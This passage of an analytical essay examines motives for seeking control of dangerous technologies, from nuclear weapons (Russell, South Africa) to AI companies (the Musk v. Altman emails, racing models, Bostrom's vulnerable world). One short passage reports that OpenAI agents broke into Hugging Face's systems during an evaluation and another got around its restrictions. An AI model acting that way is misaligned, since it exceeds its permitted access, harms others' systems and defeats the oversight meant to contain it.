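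Russell's defenders point out that an ultimatum differs from a call to attack because the other side can avoid war by giving in. Most of what Russell published was indeed conditional. But in a private letter of 1948, he accepted that the war might devastate Western Europe and still thought it would be worth fighting. It is fairest to say that he advocated a threat and meant it. Russell, a former pacifist who had warned about the love of power ten years earlier, wanted a world authority to prevent a catastrophe, but a Soviet official would mainly have noticed that it was to be established under threat of atomic attack.

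### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six atomic weapons and then destroyed them. It is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and given them all up, so its motives matter to anyone who hopes others will do the same.

President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa's nuclear weapons had been a deterrent. He cited Soviet expansion in southern Africa, the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975, and the country's isolation, which meant it could not count on outside help. If Soviet-backed forces invaded, South Africa planned to reveal the bombs, and if necessary drop one over the ocean, to shock the United States into intervening.

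Sagan found that the programme began too early to fit this explanation. The country's Atomic Energy Board started preliminary research in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines. In May 1974 it tested a scale model of a device without nuclear material, and later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of explosives and a secret test site, all before the Cubans arrived. The scientists said they had first wanted peaceful explosives for mining. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. So laboratories and the mining industry may have started the project, and the government may have found a military use for it later.

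That fits the domestic politics model, but fear could still explain why the programme continued and grew. The armed forces' engineering organisation took it over in 1978, when Cuban troops were already in Angola. A wish for prestige explains less, because the government kept the bombs secret for as long as it had them.

There are three competing explanations for South Africa's decision to disarm. De Klerk's own is that the danger had passed, because there was a ceasefire in Angola, a 1988 agreement had settled Namibia's independence, and the Cold War was over. Sagan objects that de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. But the ceasefire and the Namibia agreement were already in place by then, and they were the changes closest to South Africa's borders, which weakens Sagan's objection.

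The second explanation is that the regime was about to change. De Klerk was about to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win any free election. Before revealing the programme, his government took the weapons apart and burned the plans, the design documents and the records of its decisions. Sagan takes this as a strong sign that the government feared leaving the bombs to the ANC, or possibly to white extremists. A government that only wanted to show the world it had disarmed would have had good reason to keep the records for inspectors. But burning bomb designs also keeps them from thieves, and officials had other reasons to hide what they had done.

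Outside pressure is the third explanation for South Africa's disarmament. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted the test site in the Kalahari desert, and protests from the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries stopped the test. South Africa continued the programme and built all six of its weapons under an arms embargo and growing economic sanctions. Pressure worked better by 1989, because de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, whereas the government had previously expected it to last. Joining the NPT, which South Africa did in 1991, was one way to start.

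The reduced threat probably made it possible for South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons, and the expected change of regime best explains why it hurried and burned the programme's records. If so, de Klerk's government treated the bomb as safe in its own hands but dangerous in those of its successors. It would rather nobody had the bomb than let a rival have it, which is what someone who wants a veto would choose.

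### Leaders, laboratories and armed services

In Sagan's domestic politics model, scientists in state laboratories are often the first to want a new weapon, because the work is exciting and brings in money and prestige. They look for allies in the armed services, whose duties and budgets would grow if the weapon were built, and together they persuade politicians by emphasising foreign threats and playing down costs. Bhabha's estimate of what 50 bombs would cost India is an example of playing down costs.

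An institution's position on nuclear weapons can change, though. India's Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for a bomb under Bhabha, opposed one under Sarabhai and favoured it again after his death. Its interest in money and prestige presumably stayed much the same, so that interest alone probably does not explain the changes. In Argentina and Brazil, Sagan credits a wider political change. New civilian governments in the 1980s depended on banks and exporters who wanted access to world markets, and they abandoned nuclear programmes that had served the military and the atomic industry.

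Hymans argues that laboratories have less influence over the decision to build nuclear weapons than over whether the programme continues. Only a top leader can turn a nuclear industry into an arsenal, he argues, but the officials and engineers who carry out the decision then acquire a stake in it. Leaders also grow more certain that they were right. A later leader who doesn't share the original fear or pride may therefore find the programme hard to stop. Truman's successors inherited laboratories, factories and air force commands along with the arsenal, while de Klerk had six devices and a small secret staff.

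Rivalry comes from what each side expects of the other, not from the motives of any one leader or laboratory. Replacing the leader or closing the laboratory may therefore do little if the rival still looks dangerous. In 1946, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make the first major concession. This favours agreements that let each side check what the other is doing before it gives up much itself.

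## Why do people who warn about AI build it?

Before they started building AI, several founders of the leading AI companies feared that it could cause a catastrophe. They usually argue, much as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940, that somebody else will build the technology and that it would be worse if those people got it first. Because of a lawsuit, readers can now compare this argument with what some of the founders wrote to each other in private.

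In *Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, Elon Musk accused the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to found. The case made years of emails public. Each side had an interest in showing emails that embarrassed the other, so the selection is partisan even where the documents are genuine.

### How OpenAI began

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked.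 Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message and Musk's reply that it was probably worth a conversation.

Fear, rivalry and money all appear in Altman's short email. He wrote it in private, before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity. But he was also trying to interest a rich man who was worried about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, so he had a reason to mention Google.

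OpenAI's founders planned limits from the start. In November 2015, Altman emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI published the email during Musk's lawsuit against it, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computers. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its leading scientist, wrote that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That month Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and sketched a path from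 a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project, with no date for the last step.

The founders had begun to talk about becoming a company before Musk sent the article, so fear of China, though it may have been real, was an extra argument for something they already wanted.

### Musk's demand for control

In September 2017 the founders negotiated over who would control the new company. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares and the post of chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

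Musk's email is more moderate than OpenAI's summary of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to sixteen people, of whom he would appoint four, and said that a quarter of the influence was the least he would be comfortable with. He added that they should probably lose if everyone else they had asked to join opposed them.

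However, Musk also proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree before anyone could take or lose a seat on such a board, apart from his four seats and the three for his co-founders. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a change to the other nine seats. With four appointees, Musk would have kept a veto over who held most of the seats after his initial control ended.

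Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, then wrote on 20 September that they had made a mistake. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They recalled that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it foolish to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

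They were no more certain about Altman. They did not understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and complained that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and said this was why they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner.

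This email is the best evidence about motives in the case. It shows that two people who had worked closely with Musk and Altman, and who knew how the negotiation had gone, could not work out what either man wanted. Outsiders who have only the documents should be even less confident about the two men's motives.

Musk replied the same day that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. He had invested $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By his account, he had given money to a charity that the others hoped to get rich from.

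Altman's testimony described a clearer test of Musk's motives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that, by Altman's account, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Someone who means to give up control loses little by promising it in writing. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control when he died, Musk reportedly said that maybe it should pass to his children. But this is an opponent's recollection almost nine years later. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever, who had less at stake in the quarrel, told the court only that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

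Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He wanted Tesla, his car company, to absorb it, but OpenAI's other leaders refused, and he left in February. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. His departure fits both a wish for personal control and a sincere belief that the project would fail without him.

### The attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, a former board member, said the dismissal had no single cause, and mentioned concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman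 told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

Altman was back in five days. Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter asking for his return because, he said, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. According to Arise TV's *Ex-OpenAI scientist says he spent year gathering evidence against Altman*, board members had meanwhile explored a merger with Anthropic, a rival that seven former OpenAI leaders had founded.

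The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because OpenAI needed people who wanted him back. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so threatening to leave would not restrain him. In 2023 the threat to leave worked, but it protected the chief executive from the board. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by 2026. Anyone with a large holding had a financial reason to keep the company whole, though that does not mean he gave the court a false reason.

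The trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not settle which of them had betrayed OpenAI's safety mission, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself as the mission's defender, while Altman said Musk had wanted both profit and control. The nine jurors reached their verdict in less than two hours. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, the German broadcaster DW reported.

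### "Better us than them"

Altman's 2015 email contains most of an argument that Anthropic has since made at greater length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that a company that holds back may simply leave AI to authoritarian governments, though he also thought rushing was reckless. The argument depends on five premises.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
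2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We would handle it better than those who would otherwise lead.
4. If we build it too, we can take the lead or improve how others behave.
5. This benefit is greater than the harm we do by adding to the race.

For a single company in 2026, the first premise is hard to deny, since OpenAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic closed. But the premise doesn't specify when AGI will arrive, and timing matters. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A company that brings AGI forward by a year may therefore do serious harm even if AGI was coming anyway. Acting on the premise can also help make it true. Altman and Musk set out to keep AGI from belonging to one company, and their effort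 led to OpenAI, then to Anthropic and xAI. Each of these companies could cite the others as proof that nobody can stop.

The strength of the second premise depends on which catastrophe one fears. Who gets AI first matters enormously if the danger is that a dictator will use it to rule, but a careful builder may fail like any other if nobody knows how to control it. Brockman made the latter point to Musk in January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The founders also feared tyranny, which gave them a reason to hurry even though their fear of losing control was a reason to wait.

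Amodei denies that the risk is the same for every developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that training, safeguards and a willingness to hold a model back can make the danger very small. His argument is reasonable for misuse, since a developer can test whether its model will help make a biological weapon. It is less certain for systems more capable than any that exist. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

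The third premise has the worst record. Altman thought almost anyone would be better than Google, Sutskever and Brockman thought Musk might become a dictator, and the board came to distrust Altman. The others had earlier chosen Musk and Altman as people they could trust with AI, so some of these judgements about who is trustworthy must have been wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that people who later abuse power may start out sincerely believing they will use it well. The premise needs support from people outside the company who can inspect what it does.

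Amodei defends the fourth premise with what he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this works better for a company in the lead. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the harm in the fifth premise.

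A calculation with invented numbers shows how the fifth premise could fail. Suppose each company already in the race would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and a careful newcomer would have a 5 percent chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the total risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by a third, the total returns to 20 percent. If the newcomer has overestimated its own caution and its true risk is 15 percent, a rise of about 9 percent in each company's risk is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the real companies.

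*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists ways racing could raise everyone's risk. Racing leaves less time and money for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials who cannot bear to fall behind might even tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### A race between two hostile teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions a team takes. In a race between two teams, each gets a random capability c between 0 and μ (mu), then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

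A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Assume that neither team knows how capable either of them is, and that both have chosen the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because whichever team wins will succeed with probability s, and the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. On the other side, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/2. It will keep lowering its safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

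se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If μ is at least 2e, both teams choose complete safety. The table uses μ = 1, so a team could make up the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution. The last column uses the same formula with 3 in place of 2.

| Enmity (e) | Safety, two teams | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 33% |
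| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |

Hostility hurts the teams themselves. At e = 1, each team has a one-in-four chance of winning and succeeding, whereas each would have had a one-in-two chance if both had chosen complete safety.

This is a problem for the "better us than them" argument. A founder who convinces his staff that a rival's victory would mean dictatorship has raised e. The belief that justified joining the race then becomes a reason to take fewer precautions, and joining also adds another team to the race.

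In the model, more information about capability raises the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, the risk at e = 1 rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety. AI companies publish capability test results with every new AI system. But information from outside inspectors about a rival's precautions, which the model leaves out, could help teams trust an agreement.

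The percentages are not forecasts. The model treats all teams as alike, so it cannot represent one that is more careful by character. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, which Amodei denies in his argument for a race to the top. To include his idea, suppose that a good reputation makes up for half the speed a team loses to its precautions. The score is then c − s/2, and the safety level doubles to μ/e. With two teams and μ = 1, even fully hostile teams would choose complete safety. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree partly about how much of the lost speed a team regains by attracting staff and customers. He offers anecdotes about job candidates, but data would be useful.

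Two later models differ on whether countries and companies that share the danger would keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe is. A player who expects its rival to go ahead regardless faces the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Both could be right in different situations, since holding back makes more sense for a player whose restraint would change what its rival does.

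### When caution became expensive

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version drops that pledge for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows from the "better us than them" argument, because a careful company that stops leaves the lead to others. It also means Anthropic gave up the promise in the situation where keeping it would have hurt the company most.

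In an April blog post, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. He was referring to the wish to be the one who controls AGI, not to AGI itself, and he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Others had used the same comparison to argue against a single project. Coming from Altman, the comparison was close to a confession about his industry, but his remedy also matches OpenAI's business of supplying AI to as many people as possible.

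In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its restrictions. Because these pauses followed incidents, they show OpenAI reacting to a danger it could no longer ignore, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

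Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He reportedly left before his shares in the company had vested. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the resignation helped to make such fears mainstream. Coxon gave up money and influence over the technology, so his fear is easier to believe than that of people who stayed. His case also shows that sincere fear alone does not lead people to build AI. Those who stay must have another belief or motive, such as the belief that they can do more good from inside.

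A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

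Altman's promise is the best single piece of evidence for the race to the top, because one company adopted a limit and its main rival copied it within days. On 29 September six companies, including these two, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The companies' next actions were less clear. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei revealed on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also held back the general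 release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help develop future ones, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The account also reports that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

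### Governments that want control

Governments have wanted a say in AI for as long as the companies have. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2017 Brockman had already listed a government project as the last stage of OpenAI's path.

The US defence department and Anthropic came into open conflict in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which was meant to keep its products out of military work, and Anthropic sued. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which Altman said contained similar limits.

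Anthropic lost money and official favour by refusing, so the refusal can't be explained by a desire for this contract, although a reputation for principle may attract staff and customers. Anthropic wanted a veto over some uses of its product, but did not ask to choose the army's targets. The department could argue that voters had not elected Amodei, and that a supplier which can forbid lawful uses has power over the government. Anthropic could reply that anyone may refuse to sell a product for a purpose they think is dangerous, and that an official who wants no limits on surveillance is a poor guardian of voters' interests. Both sides had some claim to legitimacy, and neither was willing to rely on the other's restraint.

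Governments also blocked the slowdown that the companies said they wanted. President Trump rejected it, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to uphold American hegemony. The criticism had some basis, because Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China while the two countries negotiated. The Baruch Plan of 1946 had the same weakness, because in both cases the side that was ahead proposed to make everyone safer through a sequence of steps that left it ahead. The United States and China did agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which requires neither to give up any advantage.

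### Which motives fit the facts?

Many people suspected that the calls for caution were motivated by money. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed the first papers for a stock-market listing. OpenAI, worth $852 billion at the time of the trial, was preparing to list too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei asked everyone to slow down when his own company was winning. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and thinks the public should take it seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

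The timing fits both self-interest and sincere belief, so it does little to show which motivated Anthropic. In February the company loosened its pledge to pause, for cases in which it had no significant lead, and in September, when it was in front, it called for a slower pace. A company that cared only about its market position would do both, and so would one that sincerely believed "better us than them", since on that argument only the leader can safely wait.

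Money explains less about OpenAI's early years. Musk gave millions to a nonprofit, and Altman worried about Google before there was a company to own. Money explains more as the sums grow, and it can become the strongest motive even if it wasn't one at the start. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that it had influenced them by 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees.

Personal rivalry best explains the quarrels. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, and each accused the other of wanting power or profit. Altman told the court that Musk had acted out of jealousy. Rivalry does not explain why Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a competitor's proposal, unless each thought a slower race would suit him.

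Curiosity is also a motive, though there is less evidence of it than in Teller's letters. Sutskever's 2017 emails are full of excitement about robots, computer games and the chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. Nobody in the lawsuit had a reason to emphasize this excitement, because it embarrasses no one. Amodei says his original motive was the hope that AI would speed up medicine. He was a biologist, and his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with that hope has a reason to build AI even without a rival.

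Documents also support the suspicion that the companies want to write the rules. Sutskever wanted to set AGI's initial conditions, and Amodei has drafted principles for legislation. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies, and that Amodei had not addressed who would watch the regulator. But the proposals would also bind Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can report the company, and a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would constrain it more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself. In the race model, a team that slows down alone mostly hands the win to the other team, so a cautious team would ask for a stricter rule than it follows on its own, even though doing so looks hypocritical.

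Fear was probably one of the founders' real reasons, since they expressed it early, in private, and to people who could have laughed at it. They also repeatedly concluded that they were the safest people to build AI, and that conclusion came as much from distrust of particular people as from any calculation about AI. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. An extension would be better evidence of caution if a rival had pulled ahead by then, because Anthropic would be giving up the position it cites as its reason for building AI.

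## When is it right to seek control of a dangerous technology?

Whether people are right to seek control of a dangerous technology depends on how large the danger is, what other ways there are to reduce it, and how they would take control and give it up. People can prevent or cause a disaster whether they act out of selfishness or real concern. Altman and Amodei may have been sincerely afraid of AI, but we can't tell from that whether they were right to build it.

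### The duty to prevent a catastrophe

The sociologist Max Weber argued in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* that people in politics must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, a principle he called an ethic of responsibility. He contrasted it with an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what is right in itself and leave the results to God. A saint may refuse to resist evil by force, but Weber thought a politician who refused would share responsibility for its spread. By this standard, a physicist who stayed out of bomb research in 1940 to keep her conscience clean would have had to answer for what followed if Germany got the bomb first.

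Weber did not mean his ethic of responsibility as a licence to seek power. He warned politicians against vanity, and he thought no ethical theory could tell them when a good end justifies a dangerous means. Under the ethic of responsibility, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project would have to answer for Hiroshima and the arms race, as far as she could have foreseen them.

The results of a new technology are especially hard to foresee. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics had assumed a fixed human condition and a narrow range of human action. Technology has widened that range, so people now have a duty to seek knowledge that matches their power.

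They often have to act before they have that knowledge. For such cases, Jonas proposed in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that our actions should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works*, 2004). When forecasts about a technology conflict, his "heuristics of fear" is to give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of hope, as Dinneen explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (2014).

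Suppose a machine has a 99 percent chance of making everyone twice as well off and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who wants the highest expected welfare would switch it on, because 0.99 × 2 is almost twice what people have now. Jonas would refuse because, according to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he held that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

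Jonas's rule of caution is harder to apply when holding back is also dangerous, and it can become a reason to control other people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have feared that Hitler would not. Jonas's rule forbids the test. But American restraint would have saved nobody if a German test had ignited the atmosphere, so the Americans would also have had to stop the Germans.

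Jonas wondered whether an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny, and even a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. The philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the lie self-contradictory, because it would impose a responsibility that people ought to accept freely. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings meant to persuade people to change before someone forces them to. If he is right, Jonas saw tyranny as one of the disasters to fear, and people who want control should also give weight to the worse forecast of how they would use it.

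### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people could not uninvent it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret or removed the materials, and some people would have used the bomb.

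His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features.

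1. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals and small groups to break the law.
2. No reliable mechanism solves global problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The table shows the kinds of danger he has in mind.

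| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Policing that reaches everyone |
| Powerful states gain by using a weapon first | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
| Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | "Worse global warming" | Global governance |
| A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody notices | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, and a way to stop careless imitators |

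Bostrom argues for control by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. Making people kinder would help only a little against a weapon anyone can use. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. We don't know whether destroying civilisation would take one such person or thousands, and halving their number prevents disaster only if the original number was enough to cause it and the remaining half is too few.

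That leaves policing that can stop anybody and governance that can bind any state. To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems check the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. Governments might have to build such a system before they knew of a specific danger, because they could have only days or hours to respond once a dangerous method became public.

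The case for control is strong if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, because a ban that left out one country would leave every country at risk.

Bostrom, however, calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It provides a reason for surveillance and global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it. He deliberately says little about those other reasons and does not judge the balance, but he warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. The hypothesis also supports only powers to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve conflicts that would otherwise end in devastation.

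Bostrom adds that, under the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. His argument may show that somebody must be able to stop dangerous uses, but it leaves open who, so a person who accepts it still needs a separate argument that she should be the one.

One possible argument for seeking control is that it could stop someone worse from taking it first. Bostrom suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of such a crisis, and a 40 percent chance that a system built in panic would lead to tyranny. Doing nothing then carries a 10 percent risk of tyranny. A careful system with a 6 percent risk would be safer, provided it replaced the hasty one. But if its builders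 have misjudged themselves and the true risk is 15 percent, they have made tyranny more likely.

### Power over nature and power over people

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. For example, people who own aeroplanes and radio stations can stop others from using them, and anyone can be a target for bombs and propaganda. Contraceptives give the living power over whether later people exist. Lewis thought that better people might avoid abusing this power but would still have it. In his view, public ownership would only change who held the power, and even in a world state a government would hold it over the people.

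Lewis was most afraid of a generation that learned to shape the minds of everyone born after it. These "Conditioners" would decide what later people valued, but because they had rejected traditional morality, they would have only their own impulses to guide them. Carlsmith has a similar worry about people who fear AI and try to determine the values of their descendants.

Lewis's claim is too general. People everywhere gained from the eradication of smallpox, and nobody can now withhold that benefit. The claim fits technologies that a few people can withhold or use against others, including most weapons. People who take control of a dangerous technology to protect humanity also gain power over the people they protect.

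The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason why good intentions do not make such power acceptable. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does, a condition Pettit calls domination. A slave with a kind master may do what she likes every day, but only while he stays kind, so she has reason to flatter him and watch his moods. Laws also interfere with people, but they need not dominate anyone if the people subject to them control the lawmakers. If a company used overwhelmingly powerful AI to make everyone comfortable and nobody could remove its leaders, everyone would be in the slave's position.

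Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use hardly makes anyone less free. This is plausible if we can be sure how the holder and all successors will behave. But OpenAI's founders could not agree on which of them to trust after working together for less than two years.

Pettit's view allows governments to control dangerous technologies. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, everyone in a city would live at the mercy of every stranger. People would need a strong authority to protect them from each other, and a way to control that authority. Bostrom discusses one method, a surveillance system that works only when several independent groups give permission. Pettit could accept such a system if the groups answered to the people it watched, although nobody has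 shown that it could work on this scale.

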